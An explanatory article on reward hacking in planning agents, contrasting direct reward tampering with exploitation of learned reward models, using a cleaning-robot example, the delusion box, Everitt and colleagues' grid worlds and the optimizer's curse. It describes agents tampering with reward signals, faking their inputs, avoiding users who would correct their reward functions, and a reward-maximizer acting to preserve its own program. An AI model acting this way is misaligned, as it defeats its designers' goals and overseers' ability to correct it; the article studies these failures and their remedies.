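# Two forms of reward hacking in planning agents: tampering with the reward signal and exploiting a learned reward model

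## What are the two forms of reward hacking, and where in a planning agent does each occur?

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward. The designers choose the source of that number to stand for something they want, such as a won game or a clean floor, but the match is rarely perfect. Reward hacking is any case in which an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

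An agent that plans ahead can hack its reward in two different ways. It can tamper with the mechanism that delivers its reward, much as a drug acts on the brain's dopamine system, so that the reward rises even though the task isn't done. Or its planner can choose a bad course of action because the agent's learned reward model wrongly predicts a high reward, which the agent may never receive.

To distinguish the two forms of reward hacking, we need to separate the reward signal from the intended reward. The reward signal is the number the learning algorithm receives, whatever produced it. The intended reward is the score the designers would give if they saw everything. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction, using the terms "observed reward" and "intended reward".

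### The parts of a planning agent, in the order they act

Textbooks divide reinforcement learning agents into model-free and model-based ones. A model-free agent learns directly from experience which actions or situations are good. A model-based agent first estimates a model that predicts what its actions will lead to, then plans with it (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Planning is attractive because it reduces the experience an agent needs. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the best model-free players of Atari video games need millions of frames, equal to many days of play, to reach a standard that people reach in minutes.

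A model-based agent can use its model to search over possible futures just before each action, or to train a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) beforehand on imagined experience. The mechanism is easiest to see in the search before each action.

Suppose a cleaning robot works in an office. At the end of each run a person inspects the floor and types a score into a terminal, 1 for clean and 0 for dirty. The robot's loop goes like this:

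1. The world model takes the present state and a possible action and predicts the next state. Repeating the step produces an imagined future several actions long.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of actions and runs each of them through the world model.
3. The evaluator scores the imagined futures. It usually has two parts: a reward model, which predicts the reward at each step, and a value function, which predicts all the reward still to come after the last imagined step.
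4. The robot carries out the first action of the best-scoring sequence, observes the result and plans again.
5. The reward signal arrives from outside, in this case when the person types a score.
6. A learning algorithm moves the evaluator's predictions towards the signal, and the world model's predictions towards what really happened.

For a plan of H steps, the score in step 3 is

score = r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_H + V̂(s_H)

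where each r̂ is the reward model's prediction for one step and V̂(s_H) is the value function's prediction from the last imagined state. (Many systems also shrink the later terms by a discount factor.) The reward signal itself appears nowhere in this sum. It enters only at step 6, where the simplest update rule is

new r̂ = old r̂ + α × (r − old r̂)

Here r is the signal and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, which many neuroscientists think dopamine carries in the brain.

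*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a real system that follows this outline closely. MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered those games without knowing their rules. For each imagined step, its network outputs an immediate reward, a value and a suggestion for the next move, and the search relies entirely on those outputs. Each search runs 800 simulations in the board games and 50 in Atari. Training moves the predicted rewards closer to the rewards the program observed. In Atari, the target for the value function combines the observed rewards over the next few steps with the search's own estimate of everything after them. The value function therefore learns partly from the agent's own predictions, and an error in it can affect the next round of training.

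Robot controllers use the same parts. *TD-MPC2* (2023) plans over a short horizon and uses a learned value function to estimate the reward beyond it. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) gets that estimate from a group of learned critics, which are value functions trained side by side.

The distinction between model-based and model-free agents is less sharp than textbooks suggest. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates whether an agent with no explicit world model still plans. It counts an agent as planning if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and chooses its actions accordingly, regardless of how it does so internally.

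### Why the agent has to learn its evaluator

A planner usually can't score imagined futures with the real reward process. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* includes this limit in its definition of a model-based agent, which can't query the real reward function about hypothetical situations and learns about it only by observing it operate. The person at the terminal scores real floors, and nobody could score several hundred floors that the robot has imagined, many times a minute. The robot therefore needs a stand-in that it can consult at any time, and it can build one only from its record of past situations and the reward signals that followed.

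Planners also use a value function because the number of paths in an exhaustive search grows exponentially with depth. With four actions available at each step and no uncertainty about their results, ten steps already give about a million paths. Planners therefore stop the search early and use the learned value function to estimate the rest.

Some planning agents don't need a learned reward model. In chess or Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program that knows them can score a finished game exactly, even an imagined one. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had the rules but still needed a learned value function for positions where the search stopped before the end of the game. Designers can also write the reward function as a program and let the agent run it on imagined states, an approach that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work. The agent then needs no learned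 reward model, but its world model still supplies the imagined states, and a correct program can give a high score to a state that the world model got wrong.

When the evaluator is learned, nothing checks its score for an imagined future until the agent acts on it. The predictions are most reliable near situations the agent has already encountered, but nothing built into a planner keeps it near them. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), planning at the moment of decision "inherits the model's errors afresh at every step."

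### Where each form enters, with three plans

Direct reward tampering means acting in the world to change the reward signal, or the process that computes it, without doing the task. It occurs at step 5 of the loop. The agent's action affects the terminal, the sensor or the memory that stores the reward value, and the learning algorithm receives a false signal.

Reward-model exploitation means choosing a plan because the evaluator wrongly scores it as good. This happens at step 3, before the agent acts, and does not change the reward process.

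The cleaning robot has three plans. In plan A, it cleans the floor. In plan B, it drives to the terminal and types in 10. In plan C, it parks under a skylight, where the light floods its camera. Suppose the evaluator has learned from past runs that brighter images of the floor go with higher scores. Nothing in those runs was as bright as the skylight, so the evaluator extrapolates and predicts 3 for plan C, a score no past run received. It predicts 0 for plan B, because the robot has never touched the terminal and going there leaves the floor dirty.

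| Plan | Reward signal if carried out | Evaluator's prediction | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean the floor | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B: type 10 into the terminal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C: park under the skylight | 0 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that correctly predicted the reward signal would choose B, while a planner that relies on this evaluator chooses C. Neither picks A, the only option useful to the designers.

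Experience also affects the two plans differently. When the robot carries out plan C, the person types 0 and the prediction error is −3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the evaluator's prediction for C falls to 1.5, which is still above 0.9, so the robot goes back to the skylight. A second 0 lowers the prediction to 0.75, and the robot then cleans the floor. Experience therefore corrects the mistake, provided there are not too many other odd states with inflated scores. But it would reinforce plan B. If the robot accidentally reached the terminal once and entered a 10, the error would be +10, the prediction for B would rise from 0 to 5, and the robot would then prefer B to the other plans.

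These numbers are stipulated, and the most important is the 0 for plan B. An evaluator that had learned to predict whatever number ends up in the terminal would give plan B a 10, and the same planner would then tamper. So making the evaluator more accurate about the signal prevents exploitation but, if taken far enough, can make the agent tamper. Only an evaluator that was accurate about the intended reward would reliably favour A.

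Researchers have built simple agents that choose B. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, placed planning agents in small grid worlds containing a tile that replaced the reward signal with the largest number the software allowed. The agents did not always find this opportunity, but they took it consistently when they could plan far enough ahead.

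A model-free agent can also tamper with its reward, if it affects the reward channel by accident and learns from the result. It can act on a wrong value estimate too, since most such agents learn some kind of value function. But it doesn't search through many imagined futures for the highest score, so it has fewer chances to encounter a large error.

### What the literature calls them

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides reward hacking into two forms, and most later writers build on this split. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. It might do so through the feedback that trains the process, the observations that go into it, the code, or the machine register that holds the result. The paper separates the two because a more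 accurate reward function addresses gaming, while tampering may call for more secure software and hardware.

Plan B is reward tampering on this scheme. Plan C is harder to classify, because reward gaming as usually described raises the signal, whereas plan C's signal is 0. In the standard example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled one spot collecting points and never headed for the finish. Its signal was high, as an accurate evaluator would have predicted, but the intended reward was low because the scoring rules were flawed. In plan C, the scoring rules work properly and the flaw is in the agent's forecast.

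The term "reward model" adds to the confusion. Leike and colleagues use it for a network outside the agent that is trained on human feedback and supplies the reward signal. They reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze such a network and trained a new agent against it. The network's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. As in plan C, an optimizer found an error in a learned score. But here the mistaken network also produces the reward signal, so the agent's experience confirms the error, whereas the cleaning robot's experience would have corrected it.

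Everitt and colleagues set gaming aside and divide tampering into two types. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with its inputs, for instance by feeding it misleading information about the state of the world. They add that a description of states and actions isn't enough to identify tampering. Someone also has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions the designers took for granted. For example, typing into the terminal is tampering because the designers assumed the robot would leave the terminal alone.

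"Wireheading" is the older word. It goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a lever over and over to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Its meaning now varies a good deal:

- The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* gives it the narrowest sense, direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, and lists specification gaming, input tampering and reward function tampering separately.
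- *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) groups it with reward tampering, as a name for any direct manipulation of the reward channel.
- *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes it as raising the reward signal without a matching improvement on the task. Read literally, that takes in the boat as well.
- Some authors stretch it further, to planners that exploit errors in their own reward models, and treat this as a subtler kind of wireheading.

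Majha and colleagues, who give the most detailed account, conjecture that all misalignment between agent and designer is either wireheading or specification gaming. They identify six places where an agent might wirehead: the reward signal, the reward function, the observations, the function that produces the observations, the agent's beliefs, and the procedure that updates those beliefs. An agent has a motive to interfere with one of these only if its reward depends on it. For example, an agent gains nothing by corrupting its own camera if its reward depends directly on the state of the world.

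*AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead separates flaws in what the designers reward from gaps in the environment that let an agent bypass the challenge. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task. The robot's open terminal would count as a gap in the environment.

Plan C fits all of these schemes badly because they start from an agent that gains reward it has not earned. It fits better in the technical literature on planning, where *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats such failed plans as adversarial examples, inputs that happen to fool a network. Even there, the term "model exploitation" varies in meaning. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* uses it for the failure, while *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses it for any use of a world model to make decisions, good or bad.

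### Two senses of a "corrupted" reward model

A reward model can be corrupted in the sense that it is wrong because it had too little data or generalized badly, even though nobody interfered with it. The robot's evaluator is corrupted in this way when it gives the skylight a 3. The planner found an error that was there before the robot made its plan.

An agent can also corrupt a reward model by changing its stored parameters or influencing the feedback that trains them, so that the model scores things differently from then on. Everitt and colleagues call interference with the training feedback "feedback tampering". They also describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

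Both senses, error and alteration, appear in a small grid world used as a running example. The designers want the agent to gather diamonds. Two parameters, each either +1 or −1, set the reward for a diamond and for a rock. They start out reversed, an error that rewards the agent for collecting rocks and penalizes it for collecting diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the parameters change to the intended values. But the agent can also flip a parameter itself by standing on a particular tile. An agent that maximizes the signal alters the reward by setting both parameters to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

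The parameters in that grid world belong to the process that produces the reward signal, so flipping them is direct reward tampering. If the agent instead altered the evaluator inside its own planner, it would change which plans it prefers but leave the reward signal as it was. The closest case in the taxonomies is one Majha and colleagues describe under beliefs, where a cleaning agent's reward depends on how tidy it believes the room to be, and the agent edits its own memory to hold the most rewarding belief.

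Leike and colleagues note that "reward corruption" has also been used as a name for reward hacking as a whole, so a "corrupted reward" in this literature may involve a faulty model, a tampering agent, or neither. A copy of the reward model saved before the agent acted can help distinguish a faulty model from tampering. If the copy makes the same mistake, the model was already wrong. If the copy scores the case correctly, something changed the model after the copy was saved, and we still need to determine whether it was the agent or ordinary training.

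## When does a planning agent gain by tampering with its reward signal?

A planning agent gains by tampering when it scores imagined futures by the reward signal it predicts. The cleaning robot will type 10 into the terminal if it plans this way. If it instead compares the imagined floor with its current standard, typing 10 gains it nothing, because the floor would still be dirty.

### An agent that forecasts the signal

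In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examined an agent of the first kind, modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, but theorists can use it to study what a perfect planner would do.

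They then gave the agent a "delusion box", which stands for any means of altering one's own inputs. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and each round goes like this:

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts. One part acts on the inner environment, where the task is. The other part is a program for the box.
2. The inner environment responds with an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1.
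3. The box runs the agent's program on the observation, and may change any part of it.
4. The agent receives whatever comes out of the box.

At first the program leaves everything unchanged. In the office, the box might be a device on the cable between the terminal and the robot. The robot could program this device to turn every score into a 1.

The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau compare two expected values. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the box being there, and r̄ the average reward it expects from working without the box. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least p × 1, since it gets full reward whenever the box is real. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, on the generous assumption that every world without a box pays full reward. The first value is larger once

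p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box works, and an agent that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure. At r̄ = 1 the threshold is 100%, because an agent that already gets full reward has nothing to gain. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration makes p high enough for their argument to hold.

Agents that pursue something other than reward can also gain by using the box. Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose goal is defined by its observations. It programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent that scores points for predicting its next input programs the box to produce predictable inputs. Only their fourth agent has no lasting use for the box, because it seeks observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible, and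 it can't learn about the environment from a sequence it wrote itself.

The reward-maximizing agent can still observe the world after tampering, because reward is only one part of its observation and it can overwrite that part alone. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-maximizing agent acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program, because the delusion box supplies full reward for as long as the program survives.

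They present these results as arguments, not full proofs, and they make tampering unusually easy, since the agent loses nothing by using the box and the box always works. A real agent has to find a way to tamper and predict, using its world model, that it will succeed. Until then, a signal-maximizer may look well behaved. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such a system could do its task throughout training while planning to take control of the reward later.

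### Tampering as a path in a diagram

Everitt and his co-authors found a way to identify such incentives without working through each agent's calculations. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which circles stand for events, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for the quantities it maximizes. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains by influencing something only if a quantity it maximizes lies further downstream. To check whether an agent could gain by influencing something, Everitt and his co-authors therefore look for a path from a decision through that thing to a reward.

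A change that benefits the agent only by informing its later decisions is not counted as tampering, because it just helps the agent choose better. For example, a cleaning robot that wipes its camera lens may earn more reward afterwards, but only because it can see where the dirt is.

To represent tampering, the diagram needs a reward function that can change. Let S stand for the state of the world, Θ for the parameters of the reward function and R for the reward. An action A₁ can then reach the next reward by two routes:

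A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

An agent can get more reward by changing the world in a way its reward function registers, for instance by carrying a diamond to a goal area, or by changing the reward function itself. The designers want only the first, but an agent that maximizes the reward it receives has a reason to do either.

Tampering with the inputs follows a third route. Here the reward function sees only an observation O of the world, and further parameters, Θᴼ, determine how that observation depends on what is really there:

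A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

One of the paper's hypothetical cases is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving, though neither its real position nor the rule that rewards arrival has changed. Everitt and colleagues put the delusion box in this category too.

The remedy depends on whether the agent tampers with the reward function or with its inputs. An agent that has the reward function's code, as in Schmidhuber's design, can run it on imagined inputs. The agent would find it much harder to evaluate the mapping from the world to its observations, because that mapping takes the whole world as input.

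### One subscript makes the difference

Access to the reward function makes a different objective possible. At time k, an agent that maximizes the signal adds up the rewards it expects under the parameters as they will be:

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

Everitt and colleagues propose that it should instead add up the rewards that the same future states would earn under the parameters as they are now:

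R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

In current-reward-function optimization, the agent still simulates possible futures and looks for the highest total reward, but it scores every simulated step with its current reward function.

Suppose a grid holds two diamonds and five rocks. The reward function now pays 1 for each diamond brought to the goal area and nothing for a rock, and the agent can swap the two payments. If we count each delivery once, the two objectives rank the plans in opposite orders:

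| Plan | Total under the parameters as they will be | Total under the parameters as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the two diamonds | 2 | 2 |
| Swap the payments, then collect the five rocks | 5 | 0 |

The agent would get even more reward if the current parameters, Θ_k, also rewarded rocks, but it can't change them. Θ_k is already set when the agent chooses its action, so no arrow leads from the action to Θ_k, and the agent can't use the second route to reward.

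A standard model-based agent predicts the rewards that each course of action will bring. The modified agent predicts only the resulting states and evaluates them with its current reward function, so it doesn't need to predict how that function will change.

### The rocks-and-diamonds experiment

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, compared the two objectives in a small grid world. It is based on the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player can push around the words that set the rules. In the grid world, the words determine what earns reward. They correctly reward collecting diamonds at the start, whereas the running example in the longer paper starts with the wrong reward. Since the grid contains more rocks than diamonds, the agent can earn the most reward by first pushing the reward word so that rocks earn reward, and then collecting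 rocks.

The standard agent learned from the rewards it received. The current-reward-function agent learned two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. At each moment it maximized the one specified by the words on the board.

The standard agent soon learned to increase its reward by tampering, while the current-reward-function agent left the reward word alone and collected diamonds. The standard agent received more reward, but the current-reward-function agent did much better at collecting diamonds, the task the designers had set.

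This confirms the reasoning about incentives, but the conditions suited the remedy. The experimenters told the modified agent how the words described the reward, so it didn't have to learn a reward model that might be wrong. It also had to judge only the number of rocks and diamonds in the goal area, and it could not make those counts look better than they were. Both value functions belonged to a model-free agent, although the argument is about planning. The experimenters think that most model-based algorithms would be fairly easy to convert, and that model-free ones may be harder.

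Removing the incentive to tamper doesn't rule out accidental tampering, either. If the modified agent happened to bump the reward word into a new position, it would start collecting rocks, because the words on the board would then assign reward to rocks.

### Judging plans with the box itself

Daniel Dewey had proposed much the same design in 2011, under the name "observation-utility maximizer". Demski and Garrabrant explain it with the example of a box that issues rewards. If the designers build the box into the agent and tell the agent to get high output from it, the agent gains by taking control of the box. The designers might make the box intelligent and have it punish any attempt to modify it, but an agent that understood the arrangement would still gain by getting past those defences. Everitt and colleagues similarly doubt that isolating or encrypting a reward function will protect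 it from increasingly capable agents.

Alternatively, the agent can use the box to judge its plans. It predicts what will happen if it carries out a plan, feeds that prediction into the box as it is now, and takes the output as the plan's score. It scores a plan to rewire the box in the same way. Because the box was built to give high scores to something else, such as clean floors, a future with a rewired box and dirty floors scores badly. According to Demski and Garrabrant, designers can try one defence after another against a signal-maximizer and see each fail, but switching to this kind of agent removes the problem.

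That works if the designers can specify exactly what they want. Otherwise the agent has to learn it, which seems to reintroduce the danger, because something that can change may be open to tampering. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions (rules that assign a value to each possible history) and a probability for each one that depends on what the agent has done and observed. The agent values a plan by the utility functions it expects to consider likely after carrying out the plan.

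Like the objective that led to tampering, this one evaluates actions by a later standard. The post *value learners and wireheading* explains the difference with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. To behave sensibly, the drone must judge its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. But when it forecasts the change from one function to another, it treats the change as a calculation from evidence, not as a physical event. The drone therefore gains nothing by overwriting the memory chip that holds its utility function, because its probabilities for the candidate functions depend only on the evidence the plan would produce.

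The robot in the office falls between these designs. Its planner scores imagined futures with its current evaluator, as Dewey's agent does, but it learned that evaluator from the reward signal. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say that agents that learn from a step-by-step signal have an incentive to tamper, because a model that can predict the effect of tampering will also predict the extra reward. Using a learned evaluator is therefore not enough to make a planner safe. As with plan B, the outcome depends on what the evaluator has learned to predict.

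### Fooling the evaluator through its inputs

Even a correct reward function that is protected from every change gives the wrong reward when its input is false. Everitt and colleagues show this with another version of the grid. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area.

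Scoring plans with the present reward function doesn't help here, because the agent applies that function to the observations it predicts. Those observations show four diamonds, so the agent chooses the plan. Ring and Orseau had noticed the same limit, remarking that Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-rewriting agent would still use the delusion box even though it judges every rewrite by its present utility function.

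A reward function with access to everything the agent had seen and done could in principle detect the trick, because that record would include the visits to the special tile. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, because the function can reward only that way of acting. They admit that a designer who could write that function could program the behaviour directly.

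Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, offers the more practical idea of computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. For example, Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, but Hibbard is content because his mental model has them resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would change what Hibbard saw without changing that belief.

One of the paper's two worked examples shows how this affects the delusion box. A hidden bit keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. At every step the agent bets on the bit's next value, and a correct bet is worth 1. The agent normally observes the bit, but it can switch on the delusion box and choose what it observes instead.

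- With the box off, the agent knows the next value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. It averages ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875.
- With the box on, it loses track of the bit and guesses every time, so it averages 0.5.

The agent therefore leaves the box off. If its utility instead compared the bet with the observation, it could switch the box on, make every observation match its bet and score 1 on every step. The same delusion hurts an agent whose utility depends on the hidden bit, because that agent needs accurate observations to keep track of the bit.

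The protection weakens in a world without chance events. An agent that had already learned how everything in that world works could predict the bit without looking, so it would lose nothing by turning the box on. Hibbard acknowledges this, and also that two examples don't prove the point for a broad class of agents.

The approach is harder to use in practice because the designers have to define the utility before the agent has learned its world model. They must write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the agent to find the part of the model that matches. If nothing matches, the agent fails or must keep learning. In both examples, the agent first learns about its world under a separate training objective and adopts its real utility function only later.

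A reward function can also stop matching the agent's model if the model changes how it encodes beliefs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that encodes 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model that encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second, even though nothing in the world had changed.

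The world model may also be wrong. In a short 2013 note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler failures than wireheading: someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This fairly answers the charge that the design invites tampering, but a planner that picks a plan because of such an error is doing what the cleaning robot did under the skylight. Hibbard's design removes a motive for tampering but doesn't protect the agent from mistakes in the models it plans with.

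### Protecting the evaluator from correction

An agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function may also have a reason to preserve that function, even if it is a bad one. In the longer paper's grid, a current-reward-function agent starts out valuing rocks because its reward parameters are reversed, and visiting the user corrects them. If the agent takes into account that, once corrected, it will stop gathering rocks and may even remove them from the goal area, then it evaluates the correction as a loss. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent will gather rocks and avoid both the user and the tiles that alter the parameters. The agent doesn't tamper with its reward function, but it also keeps the user from correcting it.

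Hibbard proves that an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its utility function, assuming that it makes only strict improvements and that its environment can't read or alter its program. The agent judges a proposed rewrite by its current utility function, so it never finds a new one strictly better. This prevents the agent from giving itself an easier goal, but it also prevents the agent from replacing a faulty one.

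Everitt and colleagues describe a second version of the agent that doesn't resist correction. It plans as if all its future actions would follow its present reward function, ignoring that a correction would change those actions. A correction therefore doesn't change the value of its plans, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause one. In the grid, it doesn't detour to avoid the user, the user corrects the parameters, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

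However, this agent won't protect its reward function from accidents either. Which version is preferable depends on whether the designers worry more about damage to the reward function or about the agent obstructing corrections. The learning algorithm may also determine which version results. Q-learning, a standard method that values an action as if the best-rated actions will always follow it, may produce agents that ignore future corrections. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that take those corrections into account.

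Both conclusions rest on assumptions that could fail outside a grid world. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could inspect the reward function, an agent might alter it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. For the agent that looks ahead to corrections, it also matters that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. If it did, the agent might change it just to see how the user reacted.

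Another option is an agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward, much as Dewey's learner does. Such an agent would go straight to the user in the grid, because knowing what the user wants helps it choose well. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it may seek more than people are willing to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might interrogate the user by force. It can also dismiss a genuine correction, because the designers have to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes. If they get this wrong, the agent may judge the correction uninformative and carry on.

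Demski and Garrabrant add a case in which the agent understands its goal correctly and the outcome is still terrible. Suppose the agent has correctly learned to satisfy human preferences, and a drug exists that makes people want nothing except the drug. The agent could make its job much easier by handing out the drug. They write that "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked"; here, the agent leaves its own evaluator alone but changes the people whose preferences the evaluator refers to.

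### AlphaZero, a planner with a learned evaluator

AlphaZero, the board-game program that preceded MuZero, illustrates these distinctions in a working system. To choose a move, it builds a tree of possible continuations. A neural network, its value function, estimates how the game is likely to end from each new position, and the program passes that estimate back up the tree to the moves that led there. It compares moves mainly by its current value function, without predicting what reward its training process will record, although near the end of a game the rules can supply the actual result.

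Researchers disagree about whether such a program maximizes reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that training with reward doesn't generally produce one, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, and those may have been about the task. A later note limits the argument to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, and Turner accepts that AIXI is explicitly a reward-maximizer.

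By Turner's test, a tree search program optimizes reward if it finds its moves mainly by searching for imagined futures that end with a high value of the reward itself. Turner thinks AlphaZero doesn't meet this test, because its search depends on a learned evaluator, which may track something that correlated with winning in the past.

A good counterargument is that the deeper AlphaZero searches, the more branches reach finished games, where the rules determine the result and the network's estimate is not used. Training also brings the network's estimates closer to real results. With unlimited search, the errors would disappear and the program would choose the moves that lead to the best result. Its style of play fits this account. When programs of this type are ahead in Go, they will give up territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

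The argument describes a limit that AlphaZero may not reach even in simple games. Kong, Ram and Yu, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained it on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game in which players remove squares from a grid and try to avoid a poisoned corner. Perfect play is known for Connect Four and can be computed for Chomp on small boards, so they could check AlphaZero's moves against it. AlphaZero played both games strongly, but not perfectly. An office robot is much further from the limit because it can't search to the end of its working life, some of its actions are irreversible, and its surroundings change while it learns. It therefore has to rely on its evaluator for nearly every plan it considers.

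On either side's account, AlphaZero has no reason to tamper. Its world model consists of the rules of chess, and no sequence of legal moves reaches the computer that records who won. Even a program that searched only for reward would find only ways to win at chess if it used this model. A planner whose world model included that computer could also consider plans for changing the record, and would choose one if its evaluator gave the altered record a high enough score.

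## How does planning find the errors in a learned reward model?

A learned reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the agent has encountered and still cause the planner to choose a very bad plan, because the planner chooses the highest-scoring plan it can find. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. A wider search finds more plans of both kinds, so the result depends on which kind scores highest.

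### The planner as an adversary

Some alignment researchers have argued since 2022 that a planner acts as an adversary to its own reward model. The argument goes like this:

1. For most real-world goals, nobody can write a function that scores every possible state correctly, so the agent has to learn one from examples.
2. The learned function is fairly accurate near those examples. Further away it makes mistakes, and some of its scores are much too high.
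3. The planner looks for the highest score, wherever that happens to be.
4. It is often easier to reach an odd state with a wrongly high score than to reach the goal.

An error in the reward model can be easier for a planner to reach than the intended goal. The cleaning robot must complete a long series of actions to get a clean floor, and any of them can go wrong, but it only has to drive to the skylight to flood its camera with light. There are also far more possible strange images than images of a clean floor, and the planner has an error to exploit if the evaluator overrates even one of them.

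The planner is an "adversary" in the sense that it searches its own evaluator for high scores, much as an attacker searches an image classifier for adversarial examples. The word doesn't imply any intent. The search can exploit errors in the world model in the same way.

Critics reply that a real planner considers only some of the possible plans, often ones generated by a network trained on plans that worked before. Suppose a program generates 10,000 pictures with a network trained to draw faces, then keeps the five that a face classifier scores highest. The critics expect all five to be faces. Some other images would fool the classifier and score even higher, but the network rarely generates them.

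This is a good point about planners that choose among a modest number of familiar plans. It is weaker when the evaluator's scores also train the network that proposes the plans, as they do in many agents. If the evaluator overrates blue diamonds, training will most strongly reinforce the actions that obtain them, and the agent may later paint ordinary diamonds blue. The protection also weakens as the planner considers more plans.

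### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose the evaluator's error on each plan is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is then unbiased, and it overrates plans as often as it underrates them. Suppose also that one plan is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0.

The good plan scores 1 on average. Any particular worthless plan scores 0 on average, but the planner looks only at the highest score. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a table of how high that score tends to be. It averages 0.85 among three worthless plans, 1.03 among four and 1.54 among ten. The formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* extend the series to larger searches. From the same assumptions we can work out how often the planner still picks the good plan:

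| Worthless plans | Average score of the best-looking one | Chance that the planner picks the good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2% |

Only the good plan has any real value, so the last column is also the average real value of the planner's choice. As the number of worthless plans searched grows from 10 to 1,000, the chosen plan's score roughly doubles, while its average real value falls from 0.32 to 0.02.

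The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof is short. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is really best. Then

estimate(A) − value(A) ≥ estimate(A) − value(B) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B)

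The first step holds because no option is worth more than B, and the second holds because no estimate is higher than A's. The last difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. On average, A's estimate is therefore either too high or exactly right.

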